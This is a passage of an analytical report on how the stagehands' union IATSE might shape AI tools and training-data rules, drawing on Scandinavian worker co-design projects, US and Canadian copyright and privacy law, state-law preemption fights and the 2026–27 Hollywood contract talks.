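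Whether the tool gets better depends partly on who decides what "better" means. In the early 1980s, designers at the Norwegian savings banks' development center proposed buying an automated loan-processing system, with the criteria for granting a loan built into the software. A team of managers and employees at one large chain of banks reviewed the plan, and the union wanted bank workers to keep deciding whether to grant loans. The team also asked for a system that let people enter data in any order.

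Both versions could have processed loans quickly, but one would have turned loan officers into typists. The case shows that a design can preserve a skill. It doesn't show whether the design also preserves jobs, because Howard and Schneider report only what the team recommended, not how many loan officers the banks later employed.

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because expert knowledge can make a tool good enough to replace the expert. *As Hollywood jobs dry up, workers are quietly training AI models* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes writers, editors and executives who take unstable, badly organized AI training work to make ends meet. An editor who marks which of two cuts works better puts her judgment into a product. She has no say in who will use it or for what, so this work does not give her even the lowest degree of worker voice.

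Co-design gives workers more control over their tools, but it may not save their jobs. Bansler and Kraft (1994), two critics of the Scandinavian projects, wrote that a better choice of tools does little to determine how fast people must work or "whether there will be any work at all". Suppose dialogue editors help design a program that cuts their part of a film from ten days to four, and the developers agree that an editor must approve every change. The editors would keep control of the sound but lose six days of paid work.

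### The Norwegian metalworkers

Kristen Nygaard, a Norwegian computer scientist, helped create the first object-oriented programming languages, and much of today's software still uses their basic ideas. He came to realize that the programs he developed for companies could harm their workers. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union engaged him to lead a study of computers from the workers' point of view. According to *In Memory of Kristen Nygaard* (Bratteteig, Hannemyr and Kaasboll, 2003), it was the first research project on information systems for a trade union.

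Elgsaas and Hegna write that by the spring of 1973, about 120 people had helped produce eight reports, four of them from the participating workplaces. Nygaard's group counted as results whatever the union and its local branches did, with the project's support, to gain influence over information and control at work, rather than the reports themselves.

One branch had complaints that the employer expected more and more overtime at weekends. Nobody seemed to know why. The project members found that the production control system, which the company had imported unchanged, ended each planning period on a Monday, so workers had to clear the week's backlog over the weekend. The union got the deadline moved to Thursday.

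In this small but unusually complete case, the workers knew something was wrong, a specialist found the cause in the software, and the union changed it. The change cost the employer very little. One that threatened the savings from a new system would have been harder to win.

The project led to formal rights. In 1974 the tire maker Viking-Askim planned a new data system, and its workers asked Nygaard to help them negotiate with the company. They won what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement, which gave employees a right to information and a part in designing, introducing and using such systems. The national federations of unions and employers signed a similar framework agreement in 1975. Norway's Working Environment Act of 1977 then applied the idea to every enterprise. Under the act, workers and their representatives "shall take part in designing" the systems that plan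 and control their work.

Under the agreements, a local union could elect a representative responsible for technology, called a "data shop steward," and could hire an outside consultant at the company's expense. About 150,000 Norwegians, nearly a tenth of the workforce, also took a forty-hour course in how to analyze and improve their workplaces, on company time.

### What the rights achieved

Howard and Schneider studied the postal authorities' effort, begun in the late 1970s, to automate the accounts of about 450 post offices. The postal workers' union negotiated seats on the steering committee and sent two experienced members, who found that the engineers mainly wanted facts about how people worked at the counter. The two said they had become "hostage" to the technology, busy with technical details while nobody asked whether the system would make the jobs better or worse.

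The union then persuaded management to commission a separate study. An outside consultant put together two teams, sixteen postal workers in all, who spent fifteen months on it. They first described the kind of work they wanted, then tested the engineers' plans against that. The plans included centers where people would type in data all day, so the teams proposed machines in each post office that could read the forms instead. The engineers also wanted a bulky screen beside every window. The teams thought it would get between clerks and customers, and asked for a small movable display.

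The teams had no formal authority, and some of their proposals were expensive. They still changed major parts of the specifications, because the union backed them and they had learned more than anyone else about how the technology would affect the work. Asking for optical readers also meant asking for less typing work. The postal workers were willing to give up bad jobs to avoid monotony, which may have been easier for them than for freelancers who need the days of work.

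The Norwegian rights gave unions less influence over software made elsewhere. By the mid-1980s, companies were increasingly buying finished packages, often from the United States, and unions could no longer influence the design. The same could easily happen to IATSE with a commercial video model, because a studio may be able to adjust how its crews use the model but not how the developer trained it.

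A data agreement also could not protect a company from its competitors. Viking-Askim closed some of its Norwegian operations and moved production abroad, mainly to Southeast Asia. Its managers and its union came to see workers' participation in technology decisions as less urgent than saving jobs. Hollywood crews face a similar problem, because much filming has left the country.

Elgsaas and Hegna believe computers arrived in Norwegian workplaces largely without conflict because of the unions' involvement and the 1977 law. But Elgsaas had served on the steering committee of the metalworkers' project. Norway also had strong unions and a friendly Labour government, which may have prevented conflict anyway.

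Huseby and Trygstad (2026), in *English summary of Faforeport 2026:08*, surveyed shop stewards in three Norwegian unions and conducted 22 interviews between 2022 and 2025. Their findings suggest that timing remains difficult even after half a century of practice. Stewards needed to join a discussion early, but they and managers did not always agree on what "early" meant. Stewards who dealt with managers both in formal meetings and informally thought they had more influence. About one steward in four lacked enough time for the role.

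The study concerns restructuring in general rather than AI, and it measures how much influence stewards believe they have. Still, a film crew would probably find it harder to get involved early than workers at a Norwegian factory would. A freelance mixer may join a production weeks after the producer has chosen the software. Only someone with a permanent position, at a local or at the International, could be present for that decision.

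### UTOPIA and the newspaper that bought half of it

In the 1970s, computers began to take over the work of typesetters and other skilled printers. In 1981, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union joined researchers in Sweden and Denmark to design its own machines, rather than fight the new ones or simply accept them. They called the project UTOPIA, from a Swedish phrase about training, technology and products seen from a skilled worker's perspective. Swedish public bodies paid for most of it. According to Lundin's *Designing Democracy* (2011), about fifteen people took part, on behalf of unions with some 120,000 members in five countries.

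The printers could not write software and the researchers could not lay out a newspaper page, so they worked out designs together using mock-ups. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues' *Co-operative Design* describes wooden computer mice, a cardboard laser printer, paper menus, and slides that showed a page at each stage of the work. A printer could pretend to crop a photograph, notice that a command was missing, and have it added before anyone wrote code. Today an AI coding agent could probably turn a crew member's description into a working prototype in an afternoon, which removes one reason for using mock-ups.

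In 1983 the UTOPIA project published a list of requirements that workers should set for new technology, which unions used in bargaining. The Swedish state-owned publisher Liber drew on UTOPIA's designs for a $10 million newspaper system it was developing.

Liber first installed the system at *Aftonbladet*, a Swedish newspaper. UTOPIA's members had expected to help reorganize the work around it, so that printers and journalists would cooperate and the printers would keep their skills. Management refused, and the journalists' union also opposed the experiment. Kraft and Bansler (1992) report in *The Collective Resource Approach* that *Aftonbladet* bought the technology and dropped the new way of working.

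*Aftonbladet* was a Social Democratic newspaper in a country with some of the strongest unions in the world. If its managers could adopt the tool without the rest, an American studio could do so more easily. The journalists' opposition is also a warning, because IATSE's crafts could just as easily disagree about a tool.

Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a much greater extent than those in Britain and the United States. UTOPIA can hardly have contributed much to this, since its one pilot installation failed to change the work. Sweden also had a 1976 law on workers' participation in company decisions and far higher union membership than either country.

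Bødker and her colleagues, who had worked on UTOPIA, acknowledged in 2000 that the printers had come to understand the new technology at least as well as their employers did, but that their work had not become much more rewarding. The project's design method lasted. Designers around the world now involve users early and show them rough prototypes, though usually for employers and software companies and without a union taking part. Many Swedish employers later reorganized work much as the union had wanted, once managers had come to think it would raise productivity.

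### Why the Nordic projects did not spread

Kraft and Bansler concluded that the projects had barely affected ordinary Scandinavian workplaces. Local unions lacked the time and knowledge to run their own research, and employers often brought them in after making the important decisions. National union leaders cut the funding when they saw that the projects threatened their good relations with employers.

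The two critics also thought people had exaggerated the workers' rights behind the projects. Danish employers, for instance, had to tell workers about a new system and listen to their response, but could then do as they pleased. Of the four degrees, many Scandinavian workers had consultation and hoped for co-design.

Kraft and Bansler expected even less from the United States, where few workers belonged to unions and employers acted independently. Hollywood is an exception because unions represent much of the workforce on studio productions and the studios bargain together. That gives IATSE a better chance than most American unions of getting one industry-wide rule on co-design.

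The nearest American experiment went badly. In 1980 the telephone company AT&T and its unions set up Technology Change Committees, usually with three managers and three union officials each. The company also promised six months' notice of major changes. When Schneider and a colleague at Harvard studied the committees in 1983, nearly two-thirds had never met. More than half of the union representatives who answered the survey said management regularly failed to give the promised notice. Three-quarters said their discussions had never changed the design of a system or how the company introduced it.

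Management mostly sent labor relations staff, who often knew little about the technology. In one case, managers went over their presentations with lawyers to avoid revealing anything useful in bargaining. The unions sent full-time officials who were far from the shop floor and had many other duties. IATSE has the advantage that it can send people from the affected crafts to its quarterly meetings with studios, but it has no guarantee that the studio will send an engineer.

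AT&T also had more than 1,200 shop-floor committees, which did better. In Tempe, Arizona, one committee planned an office where about 120 people worked without direct supervisors, saving an estimated $250,000 in salaries. The workers were free to redesign their jobs, but AT&T decided where those jobs would be, and in 1985 it closed the office to merge it with another.

### Technology specialists in other unions

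The Norwegian data steward is the closest precedent for Arnold's post, but data stewards had agreements that gave the union access to company plans, and Arnold has no such right of her own. Norway's bank employees' union chose not to use data stewards because it feared that worker experts would hinder broad participation. It put ordinary stewards and bank staff on design projects instead. IATSE could face this problem if members come to think of AI as Arnold's responsibility.

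American unions have built up expertise in technology. The AFL-CIO has a Technology Institute, and the Communications Workers of America, which represents telephone workers, has a research director. Both sent speakers to a union summit on technology in Las Vegas in January 2024, as did IATSE, whose president spoke about AI in Hollywood. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, cited her union's dealings with an education technology company and said, "We have to engage in design." SAG-AFTRA hosted the event with the AFL-CIO, and its account does not mention any product that a developer had changed at a union's request.

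The AFL-CIO also made an agreement with Microsoft in December 2023. Its aims included getting direct feedback on AI from workers and their leaders, which IATSE welcomed as close to its own principles. That aim is not evidence that Microsoft changed anything. The agreement also included a neutrality framework, under which the company would not interfere when workers organize, and this may be worth more to unions than the feedback.

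Better evidence comes from Germany, where three industrial unions used publicly funded consultants in a project called Arbeit 2020 to study digital changes at selected plants, with the workers taking part. At several plants, this led to agreements on how the changes would proceed. But film sets have no works councils, the elected bodies with legal rights found in German plants.

TCO, a Swedish union federation with 1.3 million white-collar members, influenced manufacturers with which it had no contract. It wrote environmental standards for computer equipment and let products that met them carry its label, which manufacturers wanted because it helped them sell. Bødker and her colleagues report that by 2000 more than 100 million people were using certified computers or screens. Most of them did not know that a union was behind the label.

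This is probably the clearest case of union expertise changing a product on a large scale. However, a union may find it harder to influence AI models than screens, because workers and employers can both want a better screen but may disagree about software that keeps a second editor employed.

### The partnership with Mozilla

On December 4, 2026, IATSE announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The two will study how AI affects entertainment workers' jobs, crafts, working conditions, privacy and creative work in film, television, broadcasting and live events. They also intend to develop and apply ways to make AI more transparent, fair, safe and accountable. IATSE contributes its members' workplace experience and Mozilla its expertise in technology that serves the public.

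In 2025, Mozilla and the Berggruen Institute, a research organization in Los Angeles, held a series of assemblies on AI with creative workers in Hollywood. The Mozilla Foundation (2026) published the workers' hopes, worries and demands in a zine the following January. In a survey of participants, 97 percent used AI, but fewer than half felt confident in their technical knowledge of it, according to an earlier Mozilla Foundation release. People who attend such assemblies are probably more interested in AI than the average grip or costumer, so the 97 percent figure may be too high for IATSE's members as a whole.

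Ziyaad Bhorat, a vice president at Mozilla, said that the technology industry's approaches to Hollywood had mostly "focused on studios and marquee talent", and that Mozilla and IATSE would start with below-the-line workers. That would be a change, though these workers have the least say over what studios buy.

The announcement contains no budget, timetable or list of products. The "worker-centric technologies" that Arnold hopes for could be anything from a finished editing program to a set of guidelines. The two organizations have not announced that any studio or AI developer has joined. The metalworkers' project had four workplaces to study, and UTOPIA had a manufacturer and a newspaper. Without similar partners, crews could help design a tool that nobody uses.

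Money matters because participation takes a lot of time. When the Norwegian savings banks designed a new computer system in the early 1980s, more than eighty employees met for six days a month over five months, a total of at least 2,400 days of work. If IATSE paid eighty freelancers $500 a day to do the same, it would spend $1.2 million on their time alone, slightly more than its Defense Fund paid out in the half year to January 2026. A union that asks freelancers to volunteer will mostly hear from those who can afford to go unpaid or who have no work.

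IATSE and Mozilla could do some things without a studio's permission. They could write requirements for AI tools, as UTOPIA did, and give them to the union's negotiators. For the dialogue program, the requirements might include keeping the original recording, marking every change, and not using a production's sound to train the developer's model. They could then test products against the list and publish the results, or offer a label like TCO's. Studios worried about leaks or lawsuits might look for such a label, but they would have much less reason to want one that required them to hire a dialogue editor.

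## Consent, copyright and the law in two countries

IATSE opposes training AI on creative work without consent and compensation. Arnold endorsed the AFL-CIO's version of this demand, "explicit consent and compensation", in her winter 2026 column for IATSE Local 695. For most work on a film, however, the law gives the power to consent to the employer. Similarly, an AI developer that wanted to train a speech model on the raw sound from a television series would need permission from the studio, which almost certainly owns the recordings, rather than from the mixer who made them.

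### The case IATSE made to the Senate

The union took its case to Congress on November 29, 2023, at a Senate forum on AI and copyright. In her written statement, Holtgrewe called AI "the next frontier of large-scale online piracy". She also told the senators that IATSE members "do not own the copyrights to the works we help create", but benefit from copyright through residuals, which are payments for reuse. The union's contracts require a studio to pay residuals when it licenses a finished film to another company, and the money goes into members' health and pension plans. She argued that developers threaten this income if they copy films without paying.

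Holtgrewe also presented comments that IATSE and other entertainment unions had sent to the US Copyright Office a month earlier. The unions argued that copying a work into a training set infringes copyright even if the developer never shows the copy to anyone. They wanted developers to keep and disclose records of their training material, because copyright owners can't object to copying they don't know about.

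The unions opposed an opt-out system, in which developers could use any work until its owner objected. They wrote that their members "would have no enforcement rights" under such a system, since only copyright owners could opt out. They also opposed compulsory licensing, which lets anyone use a work at a standard rate whether or not the owner agrees. In their view, it lowers the price of creative work and forces owners to do business with people they would rather refuse.

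That is a good argument for a studio, but less obviously for a camera assistant, who can't refuse a license anyway and might do better under a law that reserved part of the fee for workers. American law already reserves a share for session musicians and backup singers, who usually own no copyright in the recordings they perform on. When an internet or satellite radio service plays a recording under the compulsory license, 5 percent of the royalty goes to funds for them. The unions preferred to negotiate such shares themselves, and cited residuals as proof that they could.

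### Who owns a costume sketch

Under American copyright law, something an employee creates as part of the job is a work made for hire. The employer counts as its author and owns the copyright from the start, unless the two sides agree otherwise in writing. Independent contractors usually keep the copyright in what they make, but film is one of the exceptions. If a producer commissions a contribution to a film and both sides sign an agreement to treat it as made for hire, the producer owns the copyright.

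A designer who draws a coat for a studio film therefore cannot use copyright to stop the studio from licensing the drawing to an AI developer, and has no automatic right to a share of the fee. The same applies to an editor who cuts the film. The studio also needs no license to train its own model on the drawing. Stricter copyright law would help the studio against outside developers, but it would not help the designer in a dispute with the studio.

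Members own some of the work that developers collect. The Canadian Animation Guild, IATSE's Local 938, told the Canadian government that training data included both artists' independent work and what they made for hire in studios. Its submission appears in *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by Canada's industry department, ISED. The local found several of its members, and companies that had hired them, on a list of artists' names connected with the image generator Midjourney. The list had become evidence in an American lawsuit.

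An artist's website might show a dragon she painted at home and a castle she designed for a studio. If a developer copies both, she can object only to the use of the dragon, because the studio holds the copyright in the castle. Theatre designers may have more to protect, because many license their designs to a production and keep the copyright. IATSE's demand for consent would give these members a choice. For most film work, consent would have to rest on something other than copyright, such as a contract requiring the studio to get the union's agreement before licensing the material.

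### What crews would get from a library deal

Actors and writers generally receive their own residual checks. Crew residuals go into shared plans, so a crew member's benefit depends more on qualifying for the plans than on which films they worked on. If a network licenses a 2015 hit in 2026, a costumer who worked on it and then left the industry gets no check, while a grip who never worked on it may have health coverage that the license helps pay for.

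If a studio licensed 1,000 films and series to an AI developer for $100 million, the studio would receive the money under present rules, and no crew member would be paid for their work on the titles. The health and pension plans would probably get nothing either. Hollywood's residual formulas generally apply to particular markets in which audiences watch a film, such as broadcast television, pay television and home video, and the developer isn't buying the right to show the films to anyone. The AI terms that IATSE won in 2024 cover how employers assign and use AI, and do not appear to set a fee for training AI on films or series.

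The union could argue that licensing a work to an AI developer triggers residuals like any other license. Holtgrewe told the Senate that residuals fall due when studios license copyrights "to others over the life of a work", which seems broad enough to include an AI developer. But she was describing the system, and an arbitrator would look at the markets listed in the contract.

If IATSE won a share, it might be small. At a hypothetical rate of 5 percent, the plans would receive $5 million. The Motion Picture Industry plans recorded about 88 million hours of work in 2024, so this would come to less than six cents an hour. If the money went instead to the people who made the films, and each title had a crew of 150, each credit would be worth about $33.

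A share of the license fee would be worth having, but even a small loss of work could easily cost the plans more. If employers contribute $8 to the plans for every hour worked, and the model trained on the library reduces work by 1 percent, the plans would lose about $7 million a year, while the $5 million might come only once.

CARFAC, which represents Canadian visual artists, wrote in its own submission to ISED that Meta had argued against licensing on the grounds that each work is such a small part of the whole that artists would gain little. CARFAC replied that artists have a right to consent and to payment even when a single work is worth very little. That is a reasonable answer for artists who own their work, but crew members who don't own theirs would first need a contract that gives them that right.

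Two variations would be even harder for the union. A developer might want unused takes, separate dialogue tracks and costume sketches, which could be more useful for training than the finished film. A formula based on viewing would be even less likely to apply to this material, because no audience watched it. Or the studio might train its own model, in which case nobody would pay a license fee. To cover that case, the union would have to bargain for a fee on training, not just a percentage of the studio's license income.

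### What American courts have decided

How much a developer would pay a studio depends partly on whether the developer needs a license. Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) explains that fair use allows people to use copyrighted work without permission in certain circumstances. Technology companies argue that their models study existing works to create new ones. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and whether it harms the market for the original.

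In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training AI on copyrighted books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026). The settlement amount is a poor guide to what a studio could charge for training, because the ruling left Anthropic facing liability for how it had obtained the books.

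Meta won a similar case that same month, *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the authors had not produced enough evidence of market harm. Both judges ruled only on the facts in front of them, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out. The Copyright Office had been similarly cautious that May, reporting that some training may be fair use and some may not.

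The first decision from an appeals court favored the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence had used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a competing product. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use and that copyright protected 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law.

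Mills reads the decision too broadly, as a general rule that training is not fair use wherever a market for licenses exists or is emerging. The court stressed that Ross's product was not generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports, though copyright lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. The decision also doesn't bind the federal courts in California or New York, which are hearing many of those cases.

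Copyright owners are already relying on it. The Copyright Alliance, which represents them, published Madigan's (2026) *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. In a brief supporting the plaintiffs in the OpenAI litigation in New York, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argued that "robust licensing markets" for AI training exist and that courts should count lost license fees as harm. If Judge Sidney Stein agrees, every library deal a studio signs will be further evidence that other developers should pay. IATSE has good reason to want that result, but the fees will go to the studios unless its contracts change.

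Some members of Congress have tried to settle the matter by statute, but the courts are still applying a fair use provision from 1976. In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies for training on their copyrighted work or personal data without consent. Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records. That would help a studio enforce its copyrights and an animator protect her own paintings, but it would not give a film editor a share of the studio's fee.

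### Why the union opposes preemption

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption, and Congress can use it to stop states from regulating a subject at all. Congress largely did so with copyright decades ago, so California couldn't simply create a second copyright for the designer of the coat. States have much more freedom to regulate other uses of AI, such as copying a person's voice, making employment decisions by algorithm or presenting a synthetic performer without telling the audience.

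On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99-1 against a ten-year ban on state AI protections, as IATSE had lobbied it to do. The margin probably made support for a ban look weaker than it was. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress also left a moratorium out of that year's defense bill.

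President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the federal government to investigate state AI laws, sue over them and withhold funds from states whose laws it opposed. IATSE called it "an invitation for lawlessness", because the order would weaken state protections before Congress had replaced them. The union cited Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, Florida's rules on deepfakes and political advertising, and two bills that New York had enacted the day before, partly to make the use of AI in film more transparent.

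An executive order can't repeal a state law. The federal government would have to convince a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says no president or agency can erase state AI laws and has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even without a court victory, the threat of losing federal money could still deter a state legislature from passing a law.

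### The case for one national rule

A film crew may shoot in Georgia for a studio in California, with editors in New York and an audience everywhere. If each state defines a synthetic performer differently, the producer may need several versions of the same disclosure. A large studio can pay lawyers to sort this out, but a small company making an editing tool might struggle. One federal rule would also protect crews in states without AI laws, and crew members who travel for work would keep their protection across state lines.

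IATSE accepts much of this. It agreed in its statement on the executive order that the country needed a national framework and a federal policy to ensure respect for copyright. But it wants states to remain free to act until Congress does. A federal law could set a minimum standard and let states add to it, which would preserve New York's rules but give companies less of the uniformity they want.

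The most ambitious attempt at a compromise was a 269-page House draft from June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have preempted state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In return, the leading AI companies would have faced audits twice a year, but House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

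GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have preempted state laws on AI development. New York's film rules might have survived as laws about how people use AI. A California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data looks much more like a law on development. The union needs these summaries to find out whether a developer has used its members' work. Audits of OpenAI or Google would be a poor substitute for them unless the auditors checked where the training data came from.

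By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law that broadly overrides state AI laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major bills on the most advanced AI models, including one from Trahan, none of which would override stronger state laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is possible. The union's chances of getting a minimum standard have probably improved, though Trump could veto it.

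### Canadian copyright and privacy law

Canadian law also makes an employer the first owner of work that an employee creates on the job, unless they agree otherwise. The employee remains the author, however, and keeps moral rights, including the right to object to changes that damage her reputation. CARFAC argued that generative models were bound to violate these rights because they often distort artists' work. But authors can waive moral rights, and producers commonly ask them to.

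Freelancers start in a somewhat better position in Canada. An independent concept artist in Toronto generally owns the copyright in her drawings until she signs it over in writing. She could in principle let a producer use a drawing in a film and keep the right to license it for AI training, but she may get a standard contract that transfers everything, and lose the job if she won't sign it.

Canada's nearest equivalent to fair use is fair dealing, which covers only listed purposes, such as research, private study, education and news reporting. The Screen Composers Guild of Canada argues in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Screen Composers* (2025) that commercial AI training is not fair dealing. Access Copyright, which licenses written work, took the same position in its submission to ISED. They may be right, but the Supreme Court of Canada has interpreted "research" generously,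 so a developer could argue that training qualifies.

Parliament could settle this, but the government has so far avoided the issue. Its consultation on copyright and generative AI ended in January 2024, and the resulting report, released more than a year later, described sharply divided views (Khan, 2025, *Feds release report on stakeholder concerns regarding copyright and generative AI policies*). The government's 50-page AI strategy, published in June 2026, did not contain the word "copyright", although the minister responsible had promised the previous summer to address the subject. Asked about the omission, Ottawa answered "stay tuned" (Global News, *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’*). Cultural groups then asked the government to take a position (Karadeglija, 2026, *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright after Ottawa releases AI strategy*).

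Privacy law covers personal information, which includes a recording of a boom operator's voice but usually not a costume sketch. Local 938 wants privacy and copyright law to work together because artists share their work publicly to build a community as well as to find jobs, and can't always separate their personal and professional lives. This argument fits many artists' websites, but it would be hard to extend to a matte painting in a studio's archive.

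The protection also depends on the province. Canada's federal privacy law generally requires businesses to get consent before collecting personal information, but it covers employees only in federally regulated industries, such as broadcasting. British Columbia has its own law for other private employers, though it lets them use some employee information without consent when reasonable for managing the job. Film crews in Ontario have no equivalent protection. In June 2026 the federal government introduced a bill to update the federal law, with new protections for children's data, according to Global News' *Liberals introduce privacy reform bill amid concerns over AI, data use*. The bill would do little for film crews unless it also applied to their employers.

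### One officer for both countries

John Lewis's point that an employer might introduce an AI tool in only one of the two countries also applies to training AI. A studio that expects trouble over crew recordings in one place can collect them in another, or film in Vancouver and send the files to a data center in Nevada. Copyright law generally depends on where the copying happens, so strict Canadian rules might not help the Vancouver crew if the developer copies their work in the United States.

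Arnold could draft a common contract clause barring employers from using material from a production to train AI, or licensing it for training, without the union's agreement, wherever the files are. If the studio went ahead anyway, the local could file a grievance against the company that signed the contract without having to prove copyright infringement in Nevada. The clause would need to cover the studio's own models and specify which benefit plan receives any money, because the Hollywood plans don't cover most Canadian work. Canadian locals bargain separately, so Arnold would have to persuade each of them to ask for the clause, and they would then have to win it in negotiations.

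Arnold could also compare what the locals already know. By the time of Local 938's submission, its members had reported that Canadian studios were trying tools including Midjourney, DALL-E and Adobe Firefly. Most of those studios were licensing models from outside companies, so they had to trust the developers' accounts of what was in the training data. If a Hollywood local was hearing about the same product, she could give both locals the same questions to ask about where the data came from and whether the developer would keep the production's files.

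The union also needs to reconcile its own positions on opt-outs. In 2023, IATSE and its allies told the Copyright Office that no country should adopt an opt-out system. Local 938 told Ottawa that a right to opt out was "essential", though it would prefer the law to protect people's work by default. Both would rather developers asked first. But if Ottawa offers only an opt-out, the Canadian local may consider it an improvement while the International considers it a bad precedent, and a developer could quote either one against the other.

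## The 2027 contract talks and the terms other unions won

IATSE's next chance to win a payment for AI training, or to close the gaps in Article L, comes in 2027. ABC News' *Hollywood crews, studios reach tentative contract deal* reported that the Basic Agreement has a three-year term. The previous contract ended on July 31, 2024, so the current one expires on July 31, 2027, a year and four days after Loeb announced Arnold's appointment. The Area Standards Agreement ends the same year.

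These talks are the first large test of the post because they reopen the AI rules for roughly 70,000 workers. Arnold chaired the subcommittee that worked on those rules in 2024 while also working in live television. This time she can prepare full-time, and anyone will be able to compare the new Article L with the old one.

### The order of bargaining

The 2024 talks began on March 4, when sixteen IATSE locals joined the Teamsters and several building trades unions to negotiate with the AMPTP over their shared health and pension plans, according to IATSE's *Day One*. TheWrap's *IATSE Begins Negotiations on Hollywood Basic Agreement With Studios* reported that the studios planned to meet next with each of the thirteen West Coast locals about issues specific to its craft.

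The general negotiations, which cover terms common to all the locals, restarted on April 29. IATSE's *Negotiations Update* lists AI and subcontracting among the subjects and says the Area Standards talks were about to begin. Loeb told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the best case was a settlement in less than two months. The two sides settled on June 25.

If the union keeps this order, a proposal's deadline will depend on its type. A right for illustrators to refuse AI would probably belong in the Art Directors Guild's own talks in early spring, and a new definition of "displacement" in the general negotiations. An idea that reaches Arnold in May could be too late for the Guild's talks but still in time for the general negotiations.

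By early December 2026, IATSE had not published any dates or demands for the 2027 talks. In her fall column for IATSE Local 695, Arnold told members that their participation would "help shape the next round of proposals" on AI, and invited them to raise ideas at committee and membership meetings. She didn't say what she would propose. The column went to members of only one of IATSE's 344 locals. Some of the locals' ideas on AI never made it into the 2024 deal, so members may be more willing to contribute this time if Arnold tells them what happens to their proposals.

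### What the writers won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) was the first union to settle with the studios in 2026. According to the WGA's summary, the contract keeps the AI protections that writers won in 2023, including the right to refuse to use AI. It also requires a company to notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' scripts, or the films and series based on them, to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers, but the company doesn't have to agree to pay them.

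The guild's main concern was its health fund, which had lost income as jobs disappeared. The guild expects the fund to receive at least $321 million in additional contributions over the contract, including $280 million in new money from the companies. Writers will also pay more. The most a person can owe in a year for care in the plan's main network rises from $1,000 to $2,500 in 2027, and writers will have to earn more to qualify for coverage.

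The writers' guild contract runs from May 2, 2026, to May 1, 2030. The studios had wanted five years instead of the usual three, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*, and the two sides settled on four. Writers approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456. More than 11,000 were eligible to vote, and about 9,000 voted in 2023.

### What the actors won, and the charge they dropped

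SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, bargained from February 9 to March 15 and again from April 27 to May 2, according to the AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The union's contract also lasts four years, until June 30, 2030. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reported that members ratified it on June 4 with 91.42 percent in favor. Dalton's Associated Press article, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026), put turnout at about 19 percent of eligible members, so roughly one eligible member in six voted for the deal.

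Many of the AI terms concern digital replicas, which SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) defines as copies of an actor's voice or likeness made with digital technology. Others concern "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like real people but are not recognizable as any particular actor. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the changes. The most important are:

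| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetics | Producer must notify the union and bargain | Producers also say they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value"; strict schedule for notice and bargaining; damages can exceed an actor's pay |
| Replicas the producer did not create | Consent and benefit contributions, with pay left to negotiation | At least the day performer rate, plus residuals where an actor would earn them |
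| Replicas used to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts on or after July 1, 2027 |
| Replicas used during a strike | No specific ban | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Licenses to train another company's public AI system | No specific duty to notify | Written notice and, on request, a meeting about the license and any payment |

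SAG-AFTRA had wanted to remove the savings on wages that producers could get by using synthetic performers instead of actors. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026) described the union's campaign for a charge that people in the industry called the "Tilly Tax," after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A production using a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund whatever it would have paid a union member for the part.

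Two studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not consider the charge because the studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical. TheWrap's article, *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, also mentions a "Tilly Tax" for commercials, so advertisers seem to have accepted a similar charge.

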